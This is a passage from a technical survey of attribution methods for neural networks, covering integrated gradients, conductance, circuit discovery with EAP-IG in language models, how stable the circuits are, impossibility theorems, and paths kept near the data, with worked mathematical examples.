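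Copying a unit affects both methods. Suppose two units have attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, and a programmer replaces the first with two identical units that each have half its outgoing weights. The attributions become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the unit that ranked second now ranks first. It is also possible to add units that cancel:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

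This network still computes the one-unit function, but between 0 and 2 its three hidden units receive attributions of 1, 10 and −10. Replacing 5 with a larger number can make the last two attributions arbitrarily large in magnitude.

### Rotating the hidden space

A rebuild can also mix the units. Take $G = h_1h_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and hidden values (1, 1), where layer IG gives (0.5, 0.5). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new hidden values are

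$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad G = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2}.$$

The rotation takes the point (1, 1) to $(\sqrt2, 0)$. Since $v$ is 0 at both ends of the path, layer IG gives (1, 0). Conductance gives the same result for any path the hidden values take, because $G$ is now a sum of single-variable functions. The total stays the same because a rotation preserves the dot product of the gradient and the change in hidden values. But $u$ and $v$ are combinations of the old units, so there is no reason for them to have the old units' attributions.

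Whether a network's hidden vector can be rotated without changing the function it computes depends on the network's design. A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, so a later rotation can't always undo the effect of rotating its input. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and no later rotation can turn it into (1, 0) because rotations preserve length.

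The residual stream has no such fixed axes. It is the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models, adds its results. Later layers read from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. If $Q$ is a rotation, then, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out,

$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW ,$$

so adjusting the weights cancels the rotation exactly. The only obstacle is the normalization step that usually comes before the multiplication. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the numbers by their root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) therefore finds that rotating every matrix that touches the stream leaves the transformer's function unchanged. An attribution to the 412th coordinate of the residual stream, for instance, depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. *Polymorphism Is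 Rotation* (2026) goes further and proposes that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to such a rotation, but the largest model it tested, Pythia-70m, is tiny by current standards.

Rotation also supplies an argument for the straight path. If the axes are arbitrary, an analyst can turn them until the first one points from $h'$ to $h$. The other coordinates are then the same at both ends, so it seems reasonable to give them no credit. The straight path gives them none because it moves only along the first axis. Any other single path leaves this axis at some point, and for some function it will give credit to a coordinate that is the same at both ends. For example, if the function is $uv$ and the path raises $h_1$ to 1 before changing $h_2$, the attribution is 1/2 to $v$ and −1/2 to $u$, even though $v$ is 0 at both ends.

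This argument implies that, for any single input, all the credit goes to the direction in which the hidden values moved, which reveals little about how the network works. To find directions that the network uses repeatedly, researchers have to combine attributions from many inputs, for example by taking their root mean square, and the result no longer satisfies completeness. Sceptics doubt that completeness is worth having and see no reason to care about the slope near the baseline. Defenders reply that without a fixed total the numbers aren't shares of anything. There is also no obvious baseline. If each layer's baseline is its average value over the data, the baselines of successive layers don't match, because a layer's average output generally differs from its output for the average input.

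### Learned embeddings

For some models, even explaining the inputs requires using the model's internal representations. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* examines a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. Each variant has the value 0, 1 or 2, and the model looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each value. It has no embedding for 0.5, so it can't be evaluated along a straight line between two genotypes, and the path has to run through the space of embeddings instead.

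Implementation invariance then fails, even for models that match on every possible input. Suppose two models both return the product of two variants, $g_1g_2$. The first embeds each variant as its own value and multiplies the embeddings. The second embeds the second variant as $\sqrt{g_2}$ and squares it later. They agree on all nine combinations of values, but for the genotype (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first model and (1/3, 2/3) for the second. The invariance proof for ordinary input features doesn't apply here, because it works out each slope from the outputs at nearby inputs, and a genotype has no inputs arbitrarily close to it. Neither does a word, so IG attributions for language models have the same problem. Equivalent models whose embeddings differ only by a rotation do get the same attributions, because the method adds up the attributions of all the numbers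 in each embedding.

The route between embeddings also matters in practice. The Parkinson's study built paths through the genotypes of real people in its training data. The resulting variant rankings had a correlation of only 0.41 with those from straight-line paths, and the two top-100 lists shared 38% of their variants. Rankings from the new paths were also more consistent across five training runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for straight-line paths.

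### How edge attribution patching finds circuits

The most prominent use of IG inside language models is to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular task almost as well as the whole. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs (blocks of ordinary hidden units), and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. Testing them one at a time is slow, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which works as follows:

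1. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one important respect. To study verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and the loss $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the output of every node $u$, written $z_u$ for the clean input and $z'_u$ for the corrupted one.
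3. Blend the embeddings of the two inputs, $e$ and $e'$, in $m$ equal steps. At each step, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every node $v$.
4. Score each edge by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the average gradient at $v$:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

5. Average the scores over all the pairs and use a greedy search to select edges with large absolute scores. Remove any node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left.
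6. Test the circuit by running the clean input with corrupted values on every edge outside it. If the metric barely changes, the circuit is faithful.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps and looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. On verb agreement, an earlier method that uses a single gradient found completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG avoided this problem. On identifying who receives an object in a sentence, EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by testing each edge directly quickly exceeded 80%.

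The scores don't depend on the arbitrary choices described above. The dot product in step 4 covers every coordinate of the residual stream, so rotating the stream has no effect. Rescaling a query and key happens inside a node and doesn't change what the node reads or writes.

EAP-IG differs from both layer IG and conductance. It takes the slopes along the input's path, as conductance does, but multiplies their plain average by the total change in the node's output. For the network that multiplies $x$ by $x^2$, this gives scores of 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1. EAP-IG can also rank components in the wrong order. Suppose the output is $x^4 + 0.8x$, where one node computes $x^2$, which is later squared, and the other passes on $x$, which is later multiplied by 0.8. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the first node contributes 1 and the second 0.8, but their scores are 0.67 and 0.8. If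 the first node computed $x^4$ itself, its score would be 1.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace the EAP-IG rule with conductance. They prove that when a model adds up the results of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much each one changes the output, and that the EAP-IG rule doesn't always do so.

### How stable the circuits are

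Comparing circuits from two equivalent models is useful only if the method gives consistent results for one model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three standard tasks with GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

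| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| A random redraw of the same examples, with repeats | 0.561 |
| New examples of the same task | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 under random redraws.

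Changing the method's settings changed the circuits more. In one Llama model, changing how the method averages scores and which replacement values it uses produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for a task about comparing years. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs. Another pair, for the task about who receives an object, had an overlap of just 0.071. That pair is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither explains much.

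*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied only settings that earlier studies had used, is somewhat more encouraging. Its circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. However, it covers only one model and one task.

Some of this instability is noise that better methods can reduce. When Wu and colleagues drew four separate samples of 1,000 examples from the same task, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 for image classifiers, using a method that combines results from 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data. But its runs differed only in the random seed, which is a milder test than changing the examples.

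But part of the variation comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses two almost entirely separate sets of edges for verb agreement, depending on the sentence template. Averaging over more sentences would combine the two sets rather than reveal a single underlying circuit.

There may also be no unique circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. More data can't help choose between these circuits, because none of them makes errors. The networks are tiny, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes similar evidence from Llama-2 7B, where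 several pathways produce the same answer in parallel.

Even two copies of the same model could therefore yield different circuits. Circuits from two functionally equivalent models show a real difference between the models only if they overlap clearly less than circuits from repeated runs on one of them.

### Should the implementation matter?

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) agrees with Sundararajan and colleagues that attributions should depend only on the function, and warns that they may otherwise reflect incidental structure instead of the model's decisions. Kim applies this reasoning to internal components and argues that if a score changes when the function doesn't, it can't be evidence about what the network has learned. This argument is persuasive if the question is why a bank refused someone a loan, since the applicant has no interest in how the computation was arranged inside the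 network.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a model's function describes its behaviour, but argue that interpretability requires understanding the process that produces that behaviour. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Perfect versions of these algorithms would compute the same function, so an explanation based only on the function would be the same for all six.

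The difference matters in practice because engineers edit networks as well as run them. Deleting one of the two cancelling units changes the output by 10. Attributions of 10 and −10 are a useful warning of this, even though an equivalent network has no such units. Shrikumar and colleagues found some evidence for this view in a digit classifier. They reset groups of units to their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' attributions. In the second layer, the average error was 256 for conductance and 146 for DeepLIFT, which is not implementation invariant. In the first layer, the errors were much closer, at 458 and 422.

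Complete implementation invariance makes little sense for hidden units, because equivalent networks can have different units, and an attribution to a unit has to depend on what that unit does. A more reasonable requirement is that attributions not depend on differences in scale, order and axes, which change how a network records its intermediate results but not the steps it takes. Sun and Toneva's test for comparing models roughly meets this requirement. It measures how well a linear transformation can convert one model's hidden values into another's, so rotating those values doesn't change the result. On a scale where 1 means the test can't distinguish two models, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

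## Models that agree on the data but differ elsewhere

Two models can give equal outputs on all real data and still get very different attributions. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data, like the readings of two perfect thermometers in the same room. All of the following models then agree on every data point, yet IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each a different attribution:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | IG attributions |
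| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $100x_1 - 99x_2$ | 1 | (100, −99) |

Every point on IG's path here has the form $(t, t)$, so it looks like a genuine record, and all four models give the same output at each point. The disagreement therefore doesn't come from unrealistic inputs along the path, which people often blame in such cases.

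The models disagree because the data determine the gradient along the line but not across it. Raising both features together leads from one real record to another, so the data determine the sum of the two slopes, which is 1 for every model in the table. Finding either slope separately requires changing one feature while holding the other fixed, but the data contain no two records that differ in only one feature.

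The same is true of any smooth curve or surface of data. If models $f$ and $g$ agree on the surface and the path $\gamma$ stays on it, then at every point of the path

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt} = 0 .$$

The changes in credit only have to sum to zero, so one feature can gain any amount if the others lose the same amount in total. Photographs allow many such changes. If realistic pictures with 4,096 pixels could vary in only 100 independent ways, the data would determine the gradient in 100 directions and leave it undetermined in the other 3,996.

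Some attribution totals must still match between the models. Suppose a third feature varies independently of the two thermometers, and the baseline is also a record with $x_1 = x_2$. The models must then have the same slope for the third feature, because changing it alone produces another possible record. The combined attribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must also be the same. Similarly, if a patient's weight is recorded in both kilograms and pounds, the models can divide the attribution differently between the two columns, but the total for weight must match. This guarantee fails if the baseline's values for the two columns are inconsistent. For example, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0.5), the attributions add up to 1 for the model $x_1$ but only 0.5 for the model $x_2$.

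In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that play interchangeable roles in the data, and a class of models whose inputs can be swapped. If a model gives two such features unequal importance, swapping its inputs produces a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. They prove from this that no ranking can match every model's attributions, stay the same for all models, and put every pair of features in order. (They call the last property "complete", which is unrelated to attributions adding up.) In the table, for example, a fixed ranking of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must contradict either the model $x_1$ or the model $x_2$, unless it allows a tie.

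### Identical labels and almost arbitrary gradients

In the thermometer example, the models differ only away from the data. If "agreement" means equal labels instead of equal scores, attributions can differ greatly even when the models agree on every possible input. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove this for classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier computes a score $h(x)$ and assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let $g$ be any unrelated function that is continuous, piecewise differentiable, and bounded above and below. Then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is another score function $\hat h$ such that

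1. $\hat h$ and $h$ give the same label to every input, and
2. $\nabla \hat h(x) = \nabla g(x)$ at every $x$ farther than $\epsilon/2$ from the nearest input with the other label.

So the gradients are arbitrary almost everywhere, and only a thin band along the decision boundary is exempt.

The construction adds a constant to $g$ wherever the label is positive, making it positive there, and subtracts a constant wherever the label is negative, making it negative there. These shifts don't change the gradient, but they create a jump at the boundary. To remove the jump, the construction multiplies the score inside the band by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The score then shrinks to zero at the boundary from both sides, so the function is continuous.

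For example, suppose a lender approves applicants when $x_1$, their income on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. The obvious score is $h = x_1 - 0.5$. Let $g = x_2$, where $x_2$ is some irrelevant feature on the same scale. Outside the band, the new score is

$$\hat h = \begin{cases} x_2 + 0.1 & \text{if } x_1 > 0.5,\\ x_2 - 1.1 & \text{if } x_1 < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The labels still depend only on income, but the gradient of the score is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0).

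The theorem is about gradients, and its effect on IG depends on the baseline. If the baseline is another approved applicant, (0.6, 0), and the input is (1, 1), IG gives (0.4, 0) for $h$ and (0, 1) for $\hat h$. If the baseline is (0, 0), the path crosses the boundary and includes the steep climb inside the band, so IG on $\hat h$ gives about 1.2 to income and 1.0 to the irrelevant feature. A numerical approximation could easily miss this climb. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 25 right-hand steps, no evaluation point falls in the band, so the computed attributions are (0, 1). The completeness check would catch the error, because the attributions add up to 1 while the score rises by 2.2.

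However, even when the path crosses the decision boundary, IG can attribute more to an irrelevant feature than to the relevant one. The score $(x_1 - 0.5)\big(0.01 + (2x_2 - 1)^2\big)$ also gives the same labels as $h$, since the second factor is always positive. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG attributes about 0.34 to income ($x_1$) and 0.67 to $x_2$, which never affects a decision.

How much this matters for real models is less clear, because the theorem shows only that $\hat h$ exists, and nobody builds classifiers this way. Black and colleagues suggest that models with identical labels are likely to have similar loss, so training might not distinguish between them. This isn't quite right, because the usual training loss also depends on scores, and a score of 0.1 is a positive prediction with low confidence. But the construction allows a larger constant. If we replace 0.1 with 10 and 1.1 with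 11, every prediction outside the band is confident and the loss there is close to zero, while the gradient is still (0, 1). The score then has to rise by 21 within a band 0.01 wide. Training usually starts from small weights and often penalises large ones, so a network is unlikely to learn such a steep change unless the data require it.

Training also affects which of the thermometer models an engineer gets. Suppose the model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every record, both weights always receive the same adjustment, and the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.9 and −0.3, they finish at 1.1 and −0.1, which are the IG attributions at (1, 1). If both start at zero, they finish at 0.5 each. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the weights shrinks the difference toward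 zero, so every starting point leads to nearly equal attributions. Caraker and colleagues list a training procedure that always returns the same model as one way to avoid the conclusion of their theorem. This makes the attribution reproducible, but the two thermometers then get equal credit because of the penalty, not because of evidence in the data.

Trained models are therefore far from arbitrary, but the choices that narrow them down may be unrelated to the data. Black and colleagues found substantial disagreement between retrained networks and proposed combining many networks to reduce it. Researchers have also deliberately altered models to change their attributions while keeping their outputs nearly the same.

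### Keeping the path near the data

Several methods try to make attributions more trustworthy by avoiding unrealistic inputs. This can work when the data fill a region with some thickness. Suppose that the data fill an L-shaped part of the unit square, where either $x_1 \le 0.2$ or $x_2 \ge 0.8$, and compare these models:

$$f = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g = x_1 + x_2 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - x_2).$$

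$f$ and $g$ agree everywhere in the L, because one of the ReLUs is always zero there. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the L and crosses a region where they differ, so IG gives (1, 1) for $f$ and (2.8, −0.8) for $g$. A path through (0.1, 0.9) stays inside the L and gives (1, 1) for both. In general, if two models agree at every point on and around the path, their gradients on the path are equal and the proof of implementation invariance applies.

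*Local Path Integration for Attribution*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, changes the baseline. The method runs the training images through the model and sorts them into clusters with similar outputs. To explain a new image, it finds the image's cluster, draws baselines from representative training images in that cluster, and averages over straight paths from those baselines. Black pixels can then get credit, which a black baseline prevents.

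It is also meant to fix a subtler problem. Yang and colleagues use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. (It is zero elsewhere, but the paths here don't go there.) With a baseline of zero, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking flips, even though the model's local weights are 3 and 1 at both inputs. Yang and colleagues call this misleading because the first feature clearly matters more when both features are above 1. Whether it is misleading depends on the question being asked, since the second feature did contribute more to the increase in the output as both features went from 0 to 1.5.

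If the baseline is (1.1, 1.1), the path to (1.5, 1.5) stays within one linear piece, and the attributions are 1.2 and 0.4, a ratio of 3 to 1. In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) claim more generally that when the baseline and the input share a linear piece, a path method satisfies both completeness and "weak dependence", meaning that the input affects the attributions only by determining which piece applies. Srinivas and Fleuret had proved that no method can have both properties in general. But sharing a piece fixes only the slopes, and the attributions still depend on how far each feature moves from the baseline. From the baseline (1.1, 1.4), they are 1.2 and 0.1, a ratio of 12 to 1.

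Real networks also have far too many pieces for the clusters to match them. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted thousands on a single line from a black image to a small photograph, whereas Yang and colleagues divide the ImageNet training images into seven or nine clusters, depending on the network. The paths don't stay realistic either, because the point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

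Local Path Integration nevertheless did well on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. One test reveals a picture's pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's output recovers, with higher scores being better. Local Path Integration scored 0.487 on one network and 0.547 on another, compared with 0.425 and 0.489 for IG. The reverse test removes pixels, and lower scores are better. Local Path Integration also beat IG on both networks in this test, but on one of them the plain gradient did better still, scoring 0.175 compared with 0.257 for Local Path Integration.

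Its clusters come from each model's own outputs, so two models that assign the same labels but different scores may get different baselines. Their attributions may differ for that reason alone, which is a drawback for comparing models that IG doesn't have.

Manifold Integrated Gradients changes the whole path. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, train a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses each picture into a short code and has a decoder that turns codes back into pictures. Every path through the space of codes then becomes a sequence of fairly realistic pictures. The method picks the path along which the picture changes least in total, by minimising

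$$\int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,D(z(t)) \right\rVert dt ,$$

where $z(t)$ is the code at time $t$ and $D$ is the decoder. It then applies the usual path formula to the pixels of $D(z(t))$. Completeness still holds, and so does implementation invariance, because the path depends on the autoencoder and not on the classifier.

This makes heat maps less noisy and harder to manipulate. On photographs of pets, a small change to the picture altered the heat map by at most 0.17 on average, compared with 0.87 for IG. Zaher and colleagues also tested pictures subtly changed to make IG produce a false heat map. On one network, the similarity between the heat maps before and after the attack was 0.87 for their method and 0.43 for IG. However, these attacks targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method. They trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's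 reconstructions, so the results may not carry over to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

Neither method gives the two models in the thermometer example the same attributions. Local Path Integration would use baselines such as (0.3, 0.3), from which the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ get (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7). For Manifold Integrated Gradients, a perfect autoencoder would need only one number, $z$, and its decoder would return $(z, z)$. The path would then be the same straight line as before and give the same attributions as before. A realistic path helps if models agree in a thick region around it, but not if the data form a thin sheet, which is all that an autoencoder with short codes can produce.

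Attributing the output to the code instead of the pixels can make the explanations agree. If two classifiers agree on every picture the decoder can produce, they are the same function of the code, so any fixed path through the codes gives them identical attributions. All the thermometer models give $z$ an attribution of 1. But these attributions no longer show which thermometer a model uses, and with longer codes they depend on which axes the autoencoder uses for the code.

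### Do equal attributions imply similar behaviour?

So far, models that agree have received different attributions. Models can also receive equal attributions and still treat a feature differently, even when it is their only feature. Suppose one model is $f(x) = x$, and the other, $g$, rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and equals $2 - x$ after that. Both return 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at the input 1, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both models. But raising the input to 1.1 increases the output of $f$ to 1.1 and reduces that of $g$ to 0.9.

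Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method that is complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the uniqueness theorems. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

In their setting, a user looks at the attributions for an input $x$ and tries to tell which of two ways the model behaves when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$. The behaviours might be "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models with the second. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove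 that for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 ,$$

so no rule can guarantee better results than the coin.

The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline, or at least part of it if there are several, lies more than $\delta$ away.
- The class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near $x$ and are piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal the slopes.

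For a single baseline $b$, the proof uses models that depend only on feature $j$. Completeness and linearity fix that feature's attribution at $f(x_j) - f(b_j)$ and every other feature's at zero. The behaviour near $x$ determines $f(x_j)$ but does not constrain $f(b_j)$, because the baseline is too far away. So for any local behaviour and any number $\phi$, there is a model with that behaviour for which feature $j$ has attribution $\phi$. In the example above, lowering the output at the baseline from 0 to −4 would change the attribution from 1 to 5 without affecting either model's behaviour near the input.

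The plain gradient does better here because, for a small enough neighbourhood, it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. IG was meant to repair the gradient, but it divides the output's whole rise from the baseline among the features rather than measuring the effect of a small change.

Attributions may still be informative without a guarantee, because the scores measure the worst case over a huge class of models, and training might avoid the bad ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They found that for models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$ and certain baselines, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

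They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

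These experiments are good evidence that the theorem matters beyond the worst case. They are less conclusive about IG in general, because they used only 20 integration steps and the image tests looked at single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

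### Replies to the impossibility theorem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that attributions unsurprisingly fail on complex functions, and shows that scoring features one at a time fails even on simple ones. For $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 1. To predict all three effects, the two attributions would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1. IG assigns 0.5 to each feature, which gets the joint effect right and both single effects wrong. In calculations with products of up to 20 features, the smallest possible total error appears to grow exponentially with the number of features.

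The proposed remedy is to score groups of features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group with a score of 1, and removing either feature removes the whole score, all three predictions are correct. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of features that its terms multiply together. Scoring groups corrects predictions about removing features, but the theorem still applies to IG because the theorem concerns small changes to features that stay present.

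Switching to another method that satisfies the same axioms is unlikely to help either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions from SHAP, IG and simpler methods with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. Agreement among the methods did not track their agreement with those effects. The attributions were well above chance at identifying sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text, but they failed to locate sentiment that the researchers had deleted.

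## When closer outputs bring closer attributions

Two models can have very different attributions even if their outputs stay within 0.01 of each other for every possible input, realistic or not, and this can still happen with a smaller tolerance.

The following sequence of functions shows why:

$$F_n(x, y) = \frac{\sin\big(n^2(x - y)\big)}{n}.$$

The output of $F_n$ is always within $1/n$ of zero, so as $n$ grows, the functions approach the model that always returns 0, whose attributions are all 0. The slope of $F_n$ is $n\cos(n^2(x-y))$ with respect to $x$ and $-n\cos(n^2(x-y))$ with respect to $y$. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $x - y$ is always 0 and the cosine is always 1, so IG assigns $n$ to the first feature and $-n$ to the second. Raising $n$ from 10 to 100 brings the outputs from within 0.1 of zero to within 0.01, but changes the attributions from 10 and −10 to 100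 and −100.

The attributions still add up to zero, as completeness guarantees. In general, if two models' outputs never differ by more than $e$, the sums of their attributions differ by at most $2e$. With a single feature, the sum is the attribution, so the problem arises only in models with at least two features, and it can affect any of them. For example, $3x + y$ has attributions (3, 1) at the input (1, 1), and adding $F_{10}$ changes them to (13, −9).

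This failure depends on the path. The graph of $F_n$ consists of narrow ripples, and the path to (1, 1) stays on the slope of a single ripple. The path to (1, 0.5) cuts across the ripples, so the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, and the attributions for $F_{10}$ are only about −0.05 and 0.03. A check on randomly chosen inputs could therefore miss the failure, but it would appear for features that stay equal along the whole path, as two yes-no answers can.

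Two ReLUs are enough to produce the same effect:

$$h(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(100(x-y) + 0.01\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(100(x-y) - 0.01\big) - 0.01 .$$

This function equals $100(x - y)$ when $x$ and $y$ are almost equal and levels off at 0.01 or −0.01 otherwise. Its attributions at (1, 1) are 100 and −100, and no kink lies on the path.

### Attributions computed from outputs alone

The Shapley value (in the baseline version used here) doesn't have this problem, because it uses only outputs. Each term in its average is the model's output with feature $i$ switched on minus its output with feature $i$ switched off. If two models differ by at most $e$ everywhere, each of these outputs changes by at most $e$, so the difference between them changes by at most $2e$. The same is true of their average:

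$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2e .$$

For $F_{10}$ at (1, 1), the Shapley values are about −0.05 and 0.05.

An intermediate method shows how the guarantee weakens as the path approaches a straight line. Suppose the path is a staircase that raises $x$ by $1/m$, then $y$ by $1/m$, and so on until both reach 1. Each feature's attribution is a sum of $m$ changes in output, so the two models' attributions can differ by up to $2me$. With $m = 1$, the path follows the edges of the square and the bound is $2e$. As $m$ grows, the staircase approaches the straight line and the bound grows without limit, so it becomes useless. For $F_{10}$, the first feature's attribution is −0.05 with $m = 1$, −0.54 with $m = 10$ and 8.4 with $m = 100$, approaching IG's value of 10.

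The Shapley bound is less reassuring for models with many features. If a picture has 10,000 pixels and the output rises by 1, the average attribution is 0.0001. Two models whose outputs agree to within 0.01 could give the same pixel attributions that differ by 0.02, or 200 times the average. The bound also requires the outputs to agree this closely at the corners of the box, which close agreement on real data doesn't establish.

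### How close the gradients must be

For IG, it is enough that the gradients are close along the path. Subtracting one IG formula from the other gives

$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(f) - \mathrm{IG}_i(g)| \le |x_i - x'_i| \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right| dt \le |x_i - x'_i| \cdot \max_{\text{path}} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

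If the largest gradient difference on the path shrinks to zero, so does the difference between the attributions. This argument requires both models to use the same path, so it doesn't cover methods that choose their path from the gradients, where a tiny change can lead to a different path.

The middle expression is often much smaller than the one on the right. The functions $\min(x, 1)$ and $\min(x, 1.01)$ have slopes of 0 and 1 when $x$ is between 1 and 1.01, so the largest difference is 1 and the right-hand bound for the input 2 is 2. But the slopes differ on only 0.5% of the path, so the middle expression is 0.01, which is exactly the difference between the attributions. The attributions of ReLU networks can therefore converge even if their gradients always differ substantially somewhere on the path, provided the parts of the path where they do become short enough.

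People usually know more about how close two models' outputs are than about their gradients. Close outputs do imply close gradients if the difference between the models, $h = f - g$, can't bend sharply. Suppose $|h| \le e$ and the second derivative of $h$ with respect to feature $i$ is at most $M$ in size. Starting at any point $z$ and raising feature $i$ by $s$ gives

$$h(z + s) = h(z) + s\,h'(z) + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac12 M s^2 .$$

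Here $h'$ is the slope with respect to feature $i$. The two values of $h$ differ by at most $2e$, so

$$|h'(z)| \le \frac{2e}{s} + \frac{Ms}{2} .$$

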